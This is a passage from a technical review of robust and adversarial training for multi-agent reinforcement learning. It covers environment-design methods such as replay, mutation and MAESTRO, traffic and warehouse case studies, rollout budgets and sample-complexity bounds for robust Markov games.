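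The 2026 follow-up by Pei and colleagues removes some of the problems with the Athens comparison. It uses 11 demand patterns, and the original controllers train on all of them in a fixed order, with episodes as long as those used for retraining. The estimator first learns against the fixed controllers, then both continue to learn together. Pei and colleagues tried this with four learning algorithms, and the worst average queues were:

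| Algorithm | 25-junction grid, before | After | Monaco, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent actor-critic | 220 | 180 | 203 | 55 |
| Actor-critic with neighbours' policies | 203 | 149 | 49 | 47 |
| Linear Q-learning | 351 | 280 | 315 | 81 |
| PPO | 250 | 34 | 215 | 55 |

Actor-critic methods train one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. Every entry improved, and all four algorithms also did better on another pattern they hadn't trained on. Patterns missing from the original training can't explain these gains.

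The extra training could still explain the gains. Retraining lasted 1,000 episodes, more than the original controllers' entire training, and again no controller spent that time on random blends. The Monaco results give some reason to suspect that it does. The actor-critic that receives its neighbours' policies had a worst queue of 49 there before any robust training, shorter than the other three algorithms' worst queues after robust training. The large gains came from controllers that had started out badly, and Pei and colleagues call the speed increases of over 100% largely a statistical artefact of this. They describe the original controllers as fully trained, but leave testing a longer period of ordinary training to future work.

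## Searching over layouts and co-players

Liu and colleagues' warehouse adversary chooses from 21 groups, and Pei and colleagues' traffic adversary sets only eight weights. A maze adversary has far more choices. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ ways to place 25 walls on a ten-by-ten grid, too many to list or simulate. A bandit could still treat each maze as an option, but it could try almost none of them, and its predictions for the rest would depend on how well it generalised from those few.

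The adversary therefore needs a generator and a way to search what the generator produces. An exhaustive search over 21 groups finds the worst group, but a search over mazes may miss some that are worse than any it finds.

### Keeping the hardest environments

PAIRED searches by training a neural network to build mazes. Prioritised level replay, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, does without a trained builder. It draws environments at random and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer. Each episode of the robust version goes as follows:

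1. With probability $p$, often one half, the program replays a stored environment. Otherwise, it draws a new one from the generator.
2. If the environment is new, the current policy attempts it without learning from it. The program scores the attempt, usually by estimated regret, and stores the environment if the buffer has room or if the score beats the lowest one there.
3. If the environment comes from the buffer, the policy attempts it and learns from it, and the program updates its score.

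A common rule for replay ranks the stored environments by score and draws each with probability proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1}{\text{rank}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The top environment is twice as likely to be drawn as the second when $\beta = 1$, and about ten times as likely when $\beta = 0.3$. Old scores become inaccurate as the policy changes, so the program reserves a share of the draws for environments it hasn't visited recently.

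In step 2, the policy learns nothing from the new environments, which make up about half of its episodes, because the minimax-regret guarantee requires it to train only on environments that the adversary has selected. If it also learned from the new ones, half of its training would be domain randomisation.

The adversary here is just a procedure for sorting and sampling. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) notes that environment design can use replay, search or evolution instead of a learned adversary. It adds that any such method makes learning less stationary, because the mixture of environments changes with the policy's history.

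### Editing stored environments

Random sampling is slow to find rare environments. Suppose a maze contains a trap only when ten particular squares are all walls, and the generator independently makes each square a wall with probability one half. On average, only one maze in 1,024 will contain the trap.

ACCEL, a method by Parker-Holder and colleagues, adds mutation to replay. It takes a high-scoring environment from the buffer, makes a small change such as adding or removing a wall, and scores the result. This can build a hard maze with ten walls one wall at a time if each wall raises the score slightly. But if the score doesn't change until all ten are in place, there is no reason to select the intermediate mazes over others. Mutation can also fill the buffer with near-copies of a few environments, while random generation keeps sampling the whole range.

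Mutation can also help find the weaknesses of a trained team. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that mutates football positions for this purpose.

### Replay and mutation in team battles

Most tests of these methods used a single agent. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) tested them on cooperative teams in a battle simulator. The allied units learn together from a shared reward, which rises when the enemy loses a larger fraction of its health than the allies do. The enemy units follow a script that picks a random action half the time.

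The generator varied either the type, position, size and strength of six terrain zones (lava, swamp or bushes) or the units' maximum health, speed and attack damage. Lee and colleagues compared domain randomisation, two versions of replay, ACCEL and selection by learnability. They trained each method for 50 million steps on each of four team line-ups, with five random seeds, and tested the teams on unseen terrain and unseen combinations of allied units.

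Most methods improved considerably on unseen terrain. Unseen units were the hardest test. Every method finished with a win rate below 50% on them, and the replay-based methods, which choose environments by estimated regret, did significantly worse than domain randomisation, which chooses them at random.

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that unit attributes have more dimensions than terrain, because their number grows with team size. Their own settings give this little support, since six zones with six numbers each have 36 parameters, while three attributes per unit come to between 24 and 54, even counting the enemy. They have better evidence for the second reason, which is that health changes the difficulty over a much wider range than the other attributes do. When they varied one attribute at a time, teams trained with varying health won far less often than teams trained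 with varying speed or damage. A very wide range of difficulty may lead the adversary to select battles that the team can't yet learn from.

The enemy followed the same script in all of these comparisons. If the adversary can also choose the other players, it has two large sets to search, the possible layouts and the possible players.

### Why the map and the opponent belong together

Samvelyan and colleagues designed MAESTRO to search both sets at once. They start from an underspecified partially observable stochastic game, which adds Dennis and colleagues' free parameters to a Markov game in which each agent receives only its own observations. The agent in training, called the student, should have the smallest possible worst-case regret:

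$$\pi_i \in \arg\min_{\pi_i} \max_{\theta,\, \pi_{-i}} \big[V^\theta(\pi^*, \pi_{-i}) - V^\theta(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})\big]$$

The maximum is over pairs of an environment $\theta$ and a co-player policy $\pi_{-i}$. Samvelyan and colleagues use a small invented table of regrets to show why the pairing matters:

| Co-player | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | $\theta_3$ | $\theta_4$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
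| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

An adversary that picks the environment and the co-player separately, each by highest average regret, chooses $\theta_3$ and C, which together give a regret of 0.4. The highest regret in the table is 0.6, for co-player A in $\theta_1$. Averaging misses this pair because A produces low regret in the other environments and $\theta_1$ produces low regret with the other co-players. Choosing one after the other doesn't help either, because once the adversary has fixed $\theta_3$ or C, no remaining choice gives a regret above 0.4.

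The same thing happened with trained agents. At the end of training, Samvelyan and colleagues estimated the student's regret in 16 random environments against every co-player in its population. In both test games, the environment with the highest average regret and the co-player with the highest average regret didn't form the pair with the highest regret.

### One buffer for each frozen opponent

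MAESTRO's co-players are frozen earlier versions of the student. MAESTRO periodically adds a new copy to the population with its own empty buffer. Each buffer holds up to 1,000 environments, scored by the student's estimated regret against that copy.

To choose a co-player, the program looks for the highest score in any buffer:

$$\arg\max_{\pi' \in \mathfrak{B}} \; \max_{\theta \in \Lambda(\pi')} \widetilde{\text{Regret}}(\theta, \pi')$$

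where $\mathfrak{B}$ is the population and $\Lambda(\pi')$ is the buffer of co-player $\pi'$. In the table above, the highest scores are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C, so the rule picks A, whose buffer has $\theta_1$ at the top.

The program usually uses the selected co-player but sometimes uses another. With $N$ co-players, it uses each unselected one with probability $\lambda/N$ and the selected one the rest of the time. Samvelyan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so with five co-players, the selected one plays 92% of the episodes and each of the others plays 2%. These occasional games keep training the student against the whole population. They also give a newly added copy a chance to build up its buffer, which at first has no scores that would lead the rule to select it.

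After choosing the co-player, the program either replays an environment from that co-player's buffer or draws and scores a new one, with equal probability. The student learns only from the replayed environments.

Each co-player needs its own buffer because a regret score applies to a specific pair of layout and co-player. If A and B shared a buffer, $\theta_1$ would keep its score of 0.6 when the student played with B, although the regret against B is only 0.1. Ordinary self-play has the same problem over time, because the student plays its current self, which changes during training.

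Freezing the opponent also helps keep one estimate of regret reliable. In laser tag, Samvelyan and colleagues estimated regret as the highest return the student had ever achieved in an environment minus the return the student now predicts. That highest return is still achievable against a frozen opponent, but may not be against one that keeps improving.

Scores can still become inaccurate because the student changes. If it learns to beat A in $\theta_1$, the stored score of 0.6 is too high until the program replays that pair.

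### What the equilibrium theorem covers

Samvelyan and colleagues prove a result for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium between the student and the adversary, the student is playing a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which only the opponent learns the environment's parameters before play begins. The student faces this disadvantage in MAESTRO in practice, because an opponent that the adversary has matched to a maze plays as if it knew the maze in advance. If both players can observe everything, the opponent has no such advantage, and the student plays a Nash equilibrium in every environment that the adversary selects.

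The theorem doesn't apply to teams, since teammates gain and lose together. It assumes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one, and Samvelyan and colleagues leave open the conditions for convergence. The theorem also lets the adversary choose from all possible opponents, while in practice it can choose only from a small set of frozen copies of the agent.

There also seems to be a gap in the proof. Its last step treats the opponent that maximises the student's regret as the one that plays best against the student, but these can be different opponents. Suppose there is only one environment, and the student earns the following:

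| Student's choice | Careless opponent | Careful opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 3 | −1 |
| Hide | 0 | 0 |

When the adversary maximises regret, the only equilibrium has the student attack 75% of the time and face the careless opponent 25% of the time. The student's regret is then 0.75 against either opponent. But it loses to the careful opponent by 0.75 on average, and it would lose nothing if it always hid. Its policy is therefore not part of a Nash equilibrium of the game itself.

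The step is valid if the best achievable return is the same against every opponent, because regret and return then rank opponents identically. Otherwise, the student still has the smallest possible worst-case regret at equilibrium, a guarantee that Dennis and colleagues proved for single agents.

### Laser tag and car racing

In the laser-tag game, two agents on a square grid try to hit each other with a beam. Each sees only the five-by-five area in front of it. When one agent hits the other, it receives a reward of 1, its opponent receives −1, and the episode ends. The generator creates a grid between 5 and 15 squares wide and covers at most half of it with walls, which sometimes leaves the agents unable to reach each other.

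In the racing game, two cars drive a lap of a randomly generated track. For each of the track's $n$ tiles, the first car to reach it earns $1000/n$ and the second earns $500/n$. The total reward varies with how many tiles the slower car reaches, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum and the theorem doesn't cover it.

| | Laser tag | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds per method | 10 | 5 |
| Policy updates | 40,000 | 4,500 |
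| Simulated steps in those updates | 328 million | 18 million |
| Test environments | 13 hand-designed maps | 21 Formula 1 tracks |
| Test episodes per pair of methods | 6,500 | 2,625 |

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six other methods. Each of these chose environments either by domain randomisation or by replay, and chose opponents separately in one of three ways:

- self-play, against the current version of the student;
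- fictitious self-play, against a past version drawn at random;
- prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours past versions that the student often loses to. With the settings used here, an opponent that the student beats half the time is 25 times as likely to come up as one it beats 90% of the time.

None of the agents had trained on the test environments, and their opponents came from other training runs. MAESTRO had the highest average return in both games. In laser tag, the self-play methods led at first, but MAESTRO soon overtook them. In racing, it outperformed each of the six methods and spent less time on the grass beside the track.

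Unlike the traffic studies, these experiments include a comparison with random choice. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested versions of MAESTRO that differed only in how they chose co-players. One chose at random, and another chose co-players that often beat the student. Both learned more slowly and were less robust than the full method, so the gain doesn't come only from having a population with separate buffers.

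The environments in the buffers changed in a way that fits the argument for a joint search. Early in laser-tag training, MAESTRO selected larger and larger grids with more walls. After stronger opponents joined the population, it selected smaller grids with dense walls, where the agents meet sooner. The replay methods that chose opponents separately also selected dense walls, but they didn't shrink the grids as much.

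MAESTRO agents also beat specialists, which had each trained on a single test environment for the same number of updates. This result is an average over four laser-tag maps and three racing tracks that the MAESTRO agents had never encountered. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute it to better preparation for unfamiliar opponents. Exploration could be another reason, since an agent that starts in a large maze may rarely meet its opponent and so rarely receive a reward. Samvelyan and colleagues didn't test the other six methods against the specialists, so any kind of varied training might have been enough to beat them.

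### When a language model writes the environments

A random generator can vary only the features that its programmer included. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, replaced it with a language model, GPT-5.2, that writes each environment as a Python program. The model writes the policies as programs too, so no neural network learns by trial and error. Each round has four steps:

1. The language model writes several revisions of the current policy, and the procedure keeps the one that succeeds most often in the newest environment.
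2. The procedure runs every stored policy in every stored environment, for 100 episodes each, and records the success rates.
3. It calculates the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate.
4. The language model writes several revisions of the newest environment, and the procedure keeps the one in which this mixture does worst.

If $m_{ij}$ is the success rate of policy $i$ in environment $j$, the weights in step 3 are

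$$p^\star = \arg\max_{p} \min_j \sum_i p_i m_{ij}$$

Suppose one policy succeeds in 100% of episodes in environment A and 20% in environment B, while another succeeds in 40% and 80%, respectively. Using the first policy a third of the time and the second two-thirds of the time gives a 60% success rate in both environments. Used alone, the first policy has a worst case of 20% and the second has a worst case of 40%. The agent draws one policy at the start of each episode and keeps it, so the 60% is an average across episodes. In environment B, a third of episodes still use the policy that usually fails there.

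Step 4 uses the lowest return as its score, so an impossible environment would always be chosen. To prevent this, Sygkounas and colleagues require every environment to pass hand-written checks, such as a search for a route through the maze and its locked doors. They suggest regret as a future alternative. *SPADE* (2026), in which a designer builds programs for a single reasoning agent, already uses a form of regret based on hints. The designer gets a higher reward when hints would improve the agent's result, so it gains nothing from a task that remains impossible even with hints.

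COvolve covers three domains: mazes with keys and doors, movement around obstacles on a flat surface, and driving in the CARLA simulator. Only the driving task has other moving actors, and these vehicles and pedestrians follow scripts, so none of the domains has a team of learning agents. The language model can rewrite the scripts along with the rest of the environment. It added drivers who brake suddenly and parked cars that narrow the lane, so the driving task is a joint search over surroundings and co-players, although the road network stays fixed.

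Sygkounas and colleagues tested the final mixture on standard tasks and a second town that hadn't appeared during the search. They compared it with the latest policy alone and with an equal mixture of all the policies:

| Test | Latest policy | Equal mixture | Optimised mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Maze with a key and door | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Maze with a locked room | 100% | 66% | 100% |
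| Driving in a new town | 62% ± 9 | 13% ± 6 | 71% ± 5 |

The optimised mixture beat the latest policy only in driving, by nine percentage points, and each figure is an average over only two runs. Its advantage was clearer on the environments found during the search, where the latest policy often failed in earlier ones that the mixture could still solve.

The language model failed in all three domains when it had to write a policy for the hardest environment straight away, so the easier environments along the way were necessary. It is less clear that they had to be adversarial, because no experiment replaced step 4 with a random choice among the candidate environments. Standard reinforcement learners also failed in the hardest mazes and obstacle courses, but the best maze policy was a planning program that recalculated its route at every step. That result therefore compares planning with learning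 more than it compares ways of choosing environments.

### Partners instead of opponents

Samvelyan and colleagues left cooperative and mixed games to future work. In 2025, a kitchen study by You and colleagues adapted their method to partners, but a recent cooperative method varies both partners and layouts without an adversary.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained an agent with copies of itself across many generated kitchens to prepare it for new partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that this isn't always enough. They used a foraging game in which two agents must meet at the same one of two goals to earn a reward. Agents trained with copies of themselves coped well with new goal positions but did worse when they also had a new partner, because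 they had developed habits that only their copies shared.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained each agent in a population separately on many layouts, and froze copies from the early, middle and late stages of training. A new agent then trained with random partners from this population in random layouts. It also learned to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner will do. With new partners and goal positions, it earned about twice as much reward as the agent trained only with itself.

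Zhang and colleagues also recruited 73 people to play Overcooked with the new agent and five others on two layouts. The new agent earned the highest average return and the best ratings for adaptability, even though four of the others had trained on those layouts and it had never encountered them. MAESTRO similarly beat the specialists, but the new agent's training pairs were random. An adversarial method for cooperative games should therefore have to beat random pairs from an equally varied population, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test one.

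An adversary that chooses partners also has to avoid useless ones. *ROTATE* (2025) trains a teammate generator to maximise the student's regret, but restricts it to teammates that meet a competence standard. Regret alone may not filter out useless partners. For example, a partner might help only after the student has turned around three times. This could produce high regret, because a student that knew the trick would do well, but learning the trick is poor preparation for working with people.

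Some researchers search for environments that help a team instead. *Scaling Multi-Agent Environment Co-Design with Diffusion Models* (2025) trains a model to predict how well the current team will do in a layout, then uses the predictions to steer a generator towards good layouts. This avoids many of the simulations needed to score each layout directly. Reversing the sign of the prediction would let an adversary use the same approach to estimate which layouts are worst for the team. The accuracy of those estimates would matter as much as the accuracy of the bandits in the warehouse and traffic studies.

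In mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly conflict, the adversary's objective must also specify whose return to reduce. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) introduces two such games with generated maps and tens of millions of possible hidden rules. It draws the rules at random to test teams of language models, without an adversary or training. In one game, players earn rewards by picking apples, which grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a shared river. In a group of five different models, one cooperative player kept the river clean, which lowered its own return. An adversary that scored this game by total return could rate it harmless, while one that scored it by the lowest individual return could select it as one of the worst.

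## How much data and simulation the estimates need

An adversary that ranks groups or mazes by the team's return has to estimate that return from simulated runs, or rollouts, whose results vary. The designer needs records to define the groups, simulations to train the estimator and more simulations to train the team. Extra simulation can't replace missing records, because it only measures more precisely how the team performs under a group that may be wrong.

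Liu and colleagues used four years of warehouse records, which provide about 70 days for each of their 21 groups if every day is on record. If a destination's share of packages varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, 70 days give its average share with a standard error of 0.24 points. Splitting the records into 208 single weeks would raise the error to 0.76 points. Pei and colleagues based their Athens traffic pattern on only five hours of traffic, in 20 recordings of 15 minutes each, from which to estimate the flows between 132 pairs of edges.

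### How many rollouts it takes to rank the groups

Suppose the returns under two groups have the same standard deviation, and the mean of the worse group is lower by $\delta$ standard deviations. After $n$ independent rollouts of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, in the same units. The averages come out in the wrong order with probability

$$\Phi\big(-\delta\sqrt{n/2}\big)$$

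where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 5% when $\delta\sqrt{n/2} = 1.645$, so

$$n = \frac{2 \times 1.645^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{5.41}{\delta^2}$$

If the means differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the adversary needs 136 rollouts of each group. Halving the difference quadruples that number. Ten rollouts per group, the number Pei and colleagues used to test their controllers, are enough only if the means differ by at least 0.74 standard deviations.

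With more groups, the worst one has to come out below all the others. A cautious designer can divide the 5% equally among these comparisons. If every other group is better by exactly the stated gap, the rollouts per group are:

| Groups | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 136 | 542 |
| 9 | 50 | 312 | 1,248 |
| 21 | 64 | 394 | 1,576 |
| 100 | 87 | 541 | 2,162 |

The number of rollouts needed per group rises slowly as groups are added, but the total is that number multiplied by the number of groups. At a gap of 0.2, ranking two groups takes 272 rollouts, and ranking 21 takes 8,274.

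These figures overstate the rollouts needed for a typical list, because the designer can drop most groups early as clearly not the worst. Using the same random numbers for each group also reduces the number of rollouts, by half if the paired results have a correlation of 0.5. Near-ties matter less than they appear to in the table, since an adversary that picks a group only 0.05 standard deviations better than the worst has lost very little. It makes sense to decide first on the smallest gap that matters.

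### Sharing data between contexts

The table covers one context and one policy. The warehouse bandit's context includes the team's joint action, which has about $10^{125}$ possible values, so running 394 rollouts per group in every context is impossible. A neural network can use what it has learned in similar contexts. If the gap between two groups is the same in 100 contexts, four rollouts per group in each context give about as much information about the gap as 400 rollouts per group in a single context.

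The saving disappears in contexts that rarely come up. A simulated day in the large warehouse has 132 decisions, so 200 days have 26,400. A context that occurs once in 1,000 decisions comes up about 26 times, or roughly once per group if the bandit picks groups at random. Since the bandit mostly picks the group it already predicts to be worst, it may never try some groups in that context. Its predictions there then come almost entirely from more common contexts, which may have a different worst group. Simulating more ordinary days adds rare contexts only slowly, so a designer who cares about them has to start some simulations in those contexts.

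### What the warehouse timings include

In the small warehouse, which has nine groups, training with the bandit converged in under 300 seconds, while exhaustive search took at least 2,900. This roughly tenfold difference is about what one would expect if simulation takes most of the time and exhaustive search simulates all nine groups at each decision. For the large warehouse, Liu and colleagues estimate that exhaustive search would take about 924 hours, or more than five weeks, on a cloud machine with 64 virtual processors.

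The paper gives no matching figure for the bandit, but the published settings allow an estimate. Training for 200 days with 132 decisions a day and 21 groups takes 554,400 simulated steps, so 924 hours works out to exactly six seconds per step. Because the result is so exact, the 924 hours may have been calculated rather than measured. At the same speed, simulating one group per decision would take 44 hours.

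Liu and colleagues say their method reduces the complexity of finding the worst group from order $m$ to order 1, where $m$ is the number of groups. This is correct for simulator calls after the bandit has learned, because the team's training then needs one call per decision, however many groups there are. The network still has to predict a reward for every group, but this takes very little time compared with six seconds of simulation.

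The claim doesn't cover the bandit's own training. The bandit has to see every group in enough contexts to predict its reward, so this cost does grow with $m$. If the team's training has $T$ decisions and the bandit's training has $B$, the totals are

$$\text{exhaustive search: } mT \qquad\qquad \text{bandit: } B + T$$

The bandit therefore saves simulation as long as $B$ is less than $(m-1)T$. In the large warehouse, $(m-1)T$ is 528,000 steps, or 4,000 simulated days. If the bandit trained for 200 simulated days, the same as the team, the total would be about 88 hours, less than a tenth of the 924 hours.

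The reported times probably leave out the bandit's training. Liu and colleagues describe it as a separate stage that ends before the team's training begins, and they don't say how long it took. In the small warehouse, that stage would have to take more than 2,600 seconds to cancel the time saved, so the bandit is very likely still faster, though perhaps not by a factor of ten. The bandit also needs an ordinary trained policy to control the warehouse while it learns, and an operator who doesn't have one would have to train it first.

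Exhaustive search isn't necessarily more accurate than the bandit. If it simulates each group only once per decision, it wrongly ranks two groups that differ by 0.2 standard deviations 44% of the time. The bandit's network averages over many decisions, so it could in principle rank such groups more accurately with far less computation.

### The traffic budget

For the nine traffic lights, Pei and colleagues publish enough settings to work out the simulated time of every stage:

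| Stage | Length of an episode | Episodes | Simulated seconds | Simulated days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 900 s | 30,000 | 27.00 million | 313 |
| Estimator | 9,600 s | 400 | 3.84 million | 44 |
| Retraining on the estimator's blends | 9,600 s | 800 | 7.68 million | 89 |

The estimator accounts for only 10% of the total and a third of what robust training adds. It learned from only 6,400 decisions because it acts once every 600 seconds. Each junction acts every second and made 27 million decisions in the first stage alone.

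Even if the weights could change only in steps of ten percentage points, there would be 19,448 ways to blend the eight patterns. The simulations couldn't have included each blend even once, let alone in different traffic, so the estimator has to rely on similar blends having similar effects, as in the warehouse. Shortening the window to 300 seconds would double the number of decisions for the same simulated time, but the reward would leave out even more of the delay from queues that outlast the window.

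### Why the theoretical bounds multiply the agents' actions

Neither study proves how many samples its estimator needs. Theorists have proved such results for robust Markov games in which each agent guards against every model within some distance of a nominal one. In these results, a sample is one query to a simulator. The learner chooses a time step, a state and a joint action, and the simulator returns a next state drawn from the nominal model. The learner seeks an approximate equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can raise its worst-case return by more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy.

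Shi and colleagues, whose fishing game appeared earlier, query every combination of step, state and joint action equally often. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples that is enough for their algorithm is

$$\frac{S H^3 D \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad D = \min\Big\{H, \frac{1}{\min_i \sigma_i}\Big\}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $A_i$ the number of actions of agent $i$ and $\sigma_i$ the radius of its neighbourhood. The product is there because the learner samples every joint action. For the nine traffic lights, it is 134 million. Researchers call its exponential growth with the number of agents the curse of multiagency. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which has the largest single $A_i$ in place of the product. For the traffic lights that is only 8, so the two bounds are almost 17 million times apart.

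Some algorithms for ordinary Markov games avoid a data requirement that grows with the product of the agents' action counts. Each agent treats the others' behaviour as part of the environment and learns only about its own actions. This works because expected value is linear, so averaging over the other agents' actions and then computing the value gives the same answer as computing the value for each combination of their actions and then averaging.

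The worst case is not linear in the transition probabilities, so averaging the transitions before taking the worst case can give a different result from averaging the worst-case values. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives an example with two possible next states, worth 0 and 1, and a radius of 0.5, which lets the adversary move up to half the probability to the bad state. Another agent chooses with equal probability between two actions, the first always leading to the bad state and the second to the good one. The worst-case value is 0 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, so the average is 0.25. If the learner averages the transitions first, each state has probability 0.5. The adversary can then move all of the good state's probability to the bad state, which makes the value 0.

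Learning from one next state at a time fails for a similar reason. If a joint action leads to either state with equal probability, its worst-case value is 0. A single sample makes one of the two states look certain, so the learner calculates 0 half the time and 0.5 the other half. Processing more samples one by one would bring the average closer to 0.25 instead of the correct value of 0.

### Formulations that avoid the product

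Two approaches from 2024 change the neighbourhood so that averaging works again. In the mixed neighbourhood of Jiao and Li, the worst-case value is $1-R$ times the expected value plus $R$ times the lowest value, and is therefore linear in the nominal distribution. Their bound on the number of samples depends on the sum of the agents' action counts, which is 72 for the traffic lights. For a fixed number of agents, it matches the lower bound they prove for this neighbourhood.

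Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead average over the other agents' actions before letting the adversary act on the result. In Wang's example, this makes the value 0 by definition. They take the idea from behavioural economics, where experiments suggest that people facing uncertain opponents apply their caution to the overall outcome rather than to each possible move separately. But the set of models then depends on how the other agents behave. A team that wants protection against errors in the road model for each specific joint action needs a different formulation. Shi, Gai and colleagues also say that their sample counts aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

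Wang's result, from November 2026, removes the product without changing the original neighbourhood. The algorithm starts at the last step of the game and works backwards, so estimates of the next states' values are always available. At each state before the last step, it does the following:

1. Each agent draws an action from its current probabilities.
2. The simulator returns a batch of next states for that one joint action.
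3. Each agent calculates a worst-case value from the whole batch, using its own radius, and adjusts the weight of the action it took.
4. The algorithm repeats these steps many times, and a random mixture of all the rounds becomes the policy for that state.

Each agent learns only from the reward of the action it tried, as in a bandit problem, so the number of rounds depends on the largest number of actions that any one agent has. The batch of samples limits the error caused by the nonlinearity of the worst-case value. With $n$ samples, the average error is at most the range of the next states' values divided by $2\sqrt{n}$, regardless of the number of states. If the values lie between 0 and 1, 100 samples keep the average error to at most 0.05.

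| Bound | Action term | Nine traffic lights | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | product | 134 million | $SH^3D/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Jiao and Li, mixed neighbourhood | sum | 72 | $SH^3D/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Shi, Gai and colleagues, averaged neighbourhood | sum | 72 | $SH^6D/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Wang, original neighbourhood | largest | 8 | $SH^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ |

(For Jiao and Li, $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/R$.)

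Compared with the older bound of Shi and colleagues for the same neighbourhood, Wang's has a much smaller action term but higher powers of $H$, $D$ and $1/\varepsilon$. In Wang's bound, the number of rounds and the batch size each grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the permitted error takes 16 times as many samples, compared with four times as many under the older bound. For nine traffic lights, ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.1 and a permitted error of 1 (a tenth of the highest possible return), the older bound is 1.3 trillion samples per state and Wang's is 8 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the permitted error is 0.1, Wang's bound is smaller by a factor of less than two.

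Training with 8 billion samples for every state is infeasible. However, these guarantees cover the hardest possible game, and a real traffic network may need far fewer samples. Wang's result shows that the number of samples need not grow exponentially with the number of agents, even for the original neighbourhood. It is still unknown whether the fourth power of $1/\varepsilon$ is necessary.

### What the theory assumes

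All four bounds assume that the learner can query the simulator at any state. The warehouse and traffic estimators instead simulate whole days or episodes, so they use data only from states that the current policy reaches. A designer could come closer to meeting this assumption by saving and restoring simulator states, but a team that learns on real roads can't do this.

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* finds that learning without a simulator can be impossible. In its hardest example, the worst-case model leads to states that never occur during training. If a traffic network never gridlocks during training, for instance, its controllers can't learn how bad gridlock would be or how to get out of it. Their total shortfall then grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The paper's algorithm handles easier cases by adding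 a bonus to the estimated value of joint actions it has rarely tried, but its upper bound on the shortfall grows with the number of joint actions.

Earlier online guarantees avoided some of this difficulty by covering only a very small neighbourhood. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) criticises one guarantee that limits the radius to at most the greater of $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$ and $p_{\min}/H$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability. With $S = 1{,}000$ states, $H = 10$ steps, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $p_{\min} = 0.001$, the adversary could move at most 0.01 percentage points of probability.

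The number of states is an obstacle too. If each of the 72 movements in the traffic grid can have a queue of 0 to 10 vehicles, there are about $10^{75}$ combinations before counting speeds. One remedy is to describe states and actions by a short list of features and assume that rewards and transitions are linear in them. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) uses this approach to avoid the product of the agents' action counts in very large or continuous state spaces, both with a simulator and online. It gives each agent its own linear model, a weaker assumption than the single shared model in the 2025 paper. Traffic may not fit either model when queues block a neighbouring junction.

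The bounds also apply to reaching an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its behavior alone. A team can be in equilibrium and still perform poorly. Suppose two junctions earn 10 if both follow plan A, 5 if both follow plan B, and nothing otherwise. Both following plan B is an equilibrium, because either junction would lose by switching alone. Under the bounds, plan B would count as a success even though plan A earns twice as much.

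### Designing environments with few interactions

Most environment-design methods assume that the adversary, or teacher, can keep generating environments throughout training. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) limits the teacher to 50 environments per student. Its method, SHED, describes the student by its scores on 10 or 15 fixed evaluation environments. The teacher uses these scores to choose the next training environment. Its reward is the total improvement in the scores, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven.

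The teacher needs many examples of how training changes a student, and each one requires training a student for a while. SHED therefore trains a diffusion model, a type of model best known for generating images, to predict the student's next scores from its current scores and the chosen environment. The teacher learns from a mixture of real and predicted examples.

Students trained with SHED did better on unseen environments than those trained with domain randomisation, PAIRED or ACCEL. The tasks were landing a spacecraft, walking over rough ground and solving mazes, each run with five random seeds. Without the predicted examples, SHED only matched ACCEL in the landing and maze tasks, which suggests that the examples helped. However, each student received 1,000 policy updates, compared with 30,000 in the original ACCEL experiments, so the results show an advantage only for short training.

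The limit of 50 environments per student also excludes the environments needed to train the teacher, which first uses 50 students and 2,500 environments. Training one new student afterwards brings the total to 2,550, while training 50 new students lowers the average to 100 environments per new student. Measuring the scores after each training environment adds another 500 to 750 evaluations per student, just as scoring by learnability needs extra rollouts to measure success rates. Even 50 environments can require a lot of simulation, since student training in the walking task runs for 10 million steps.

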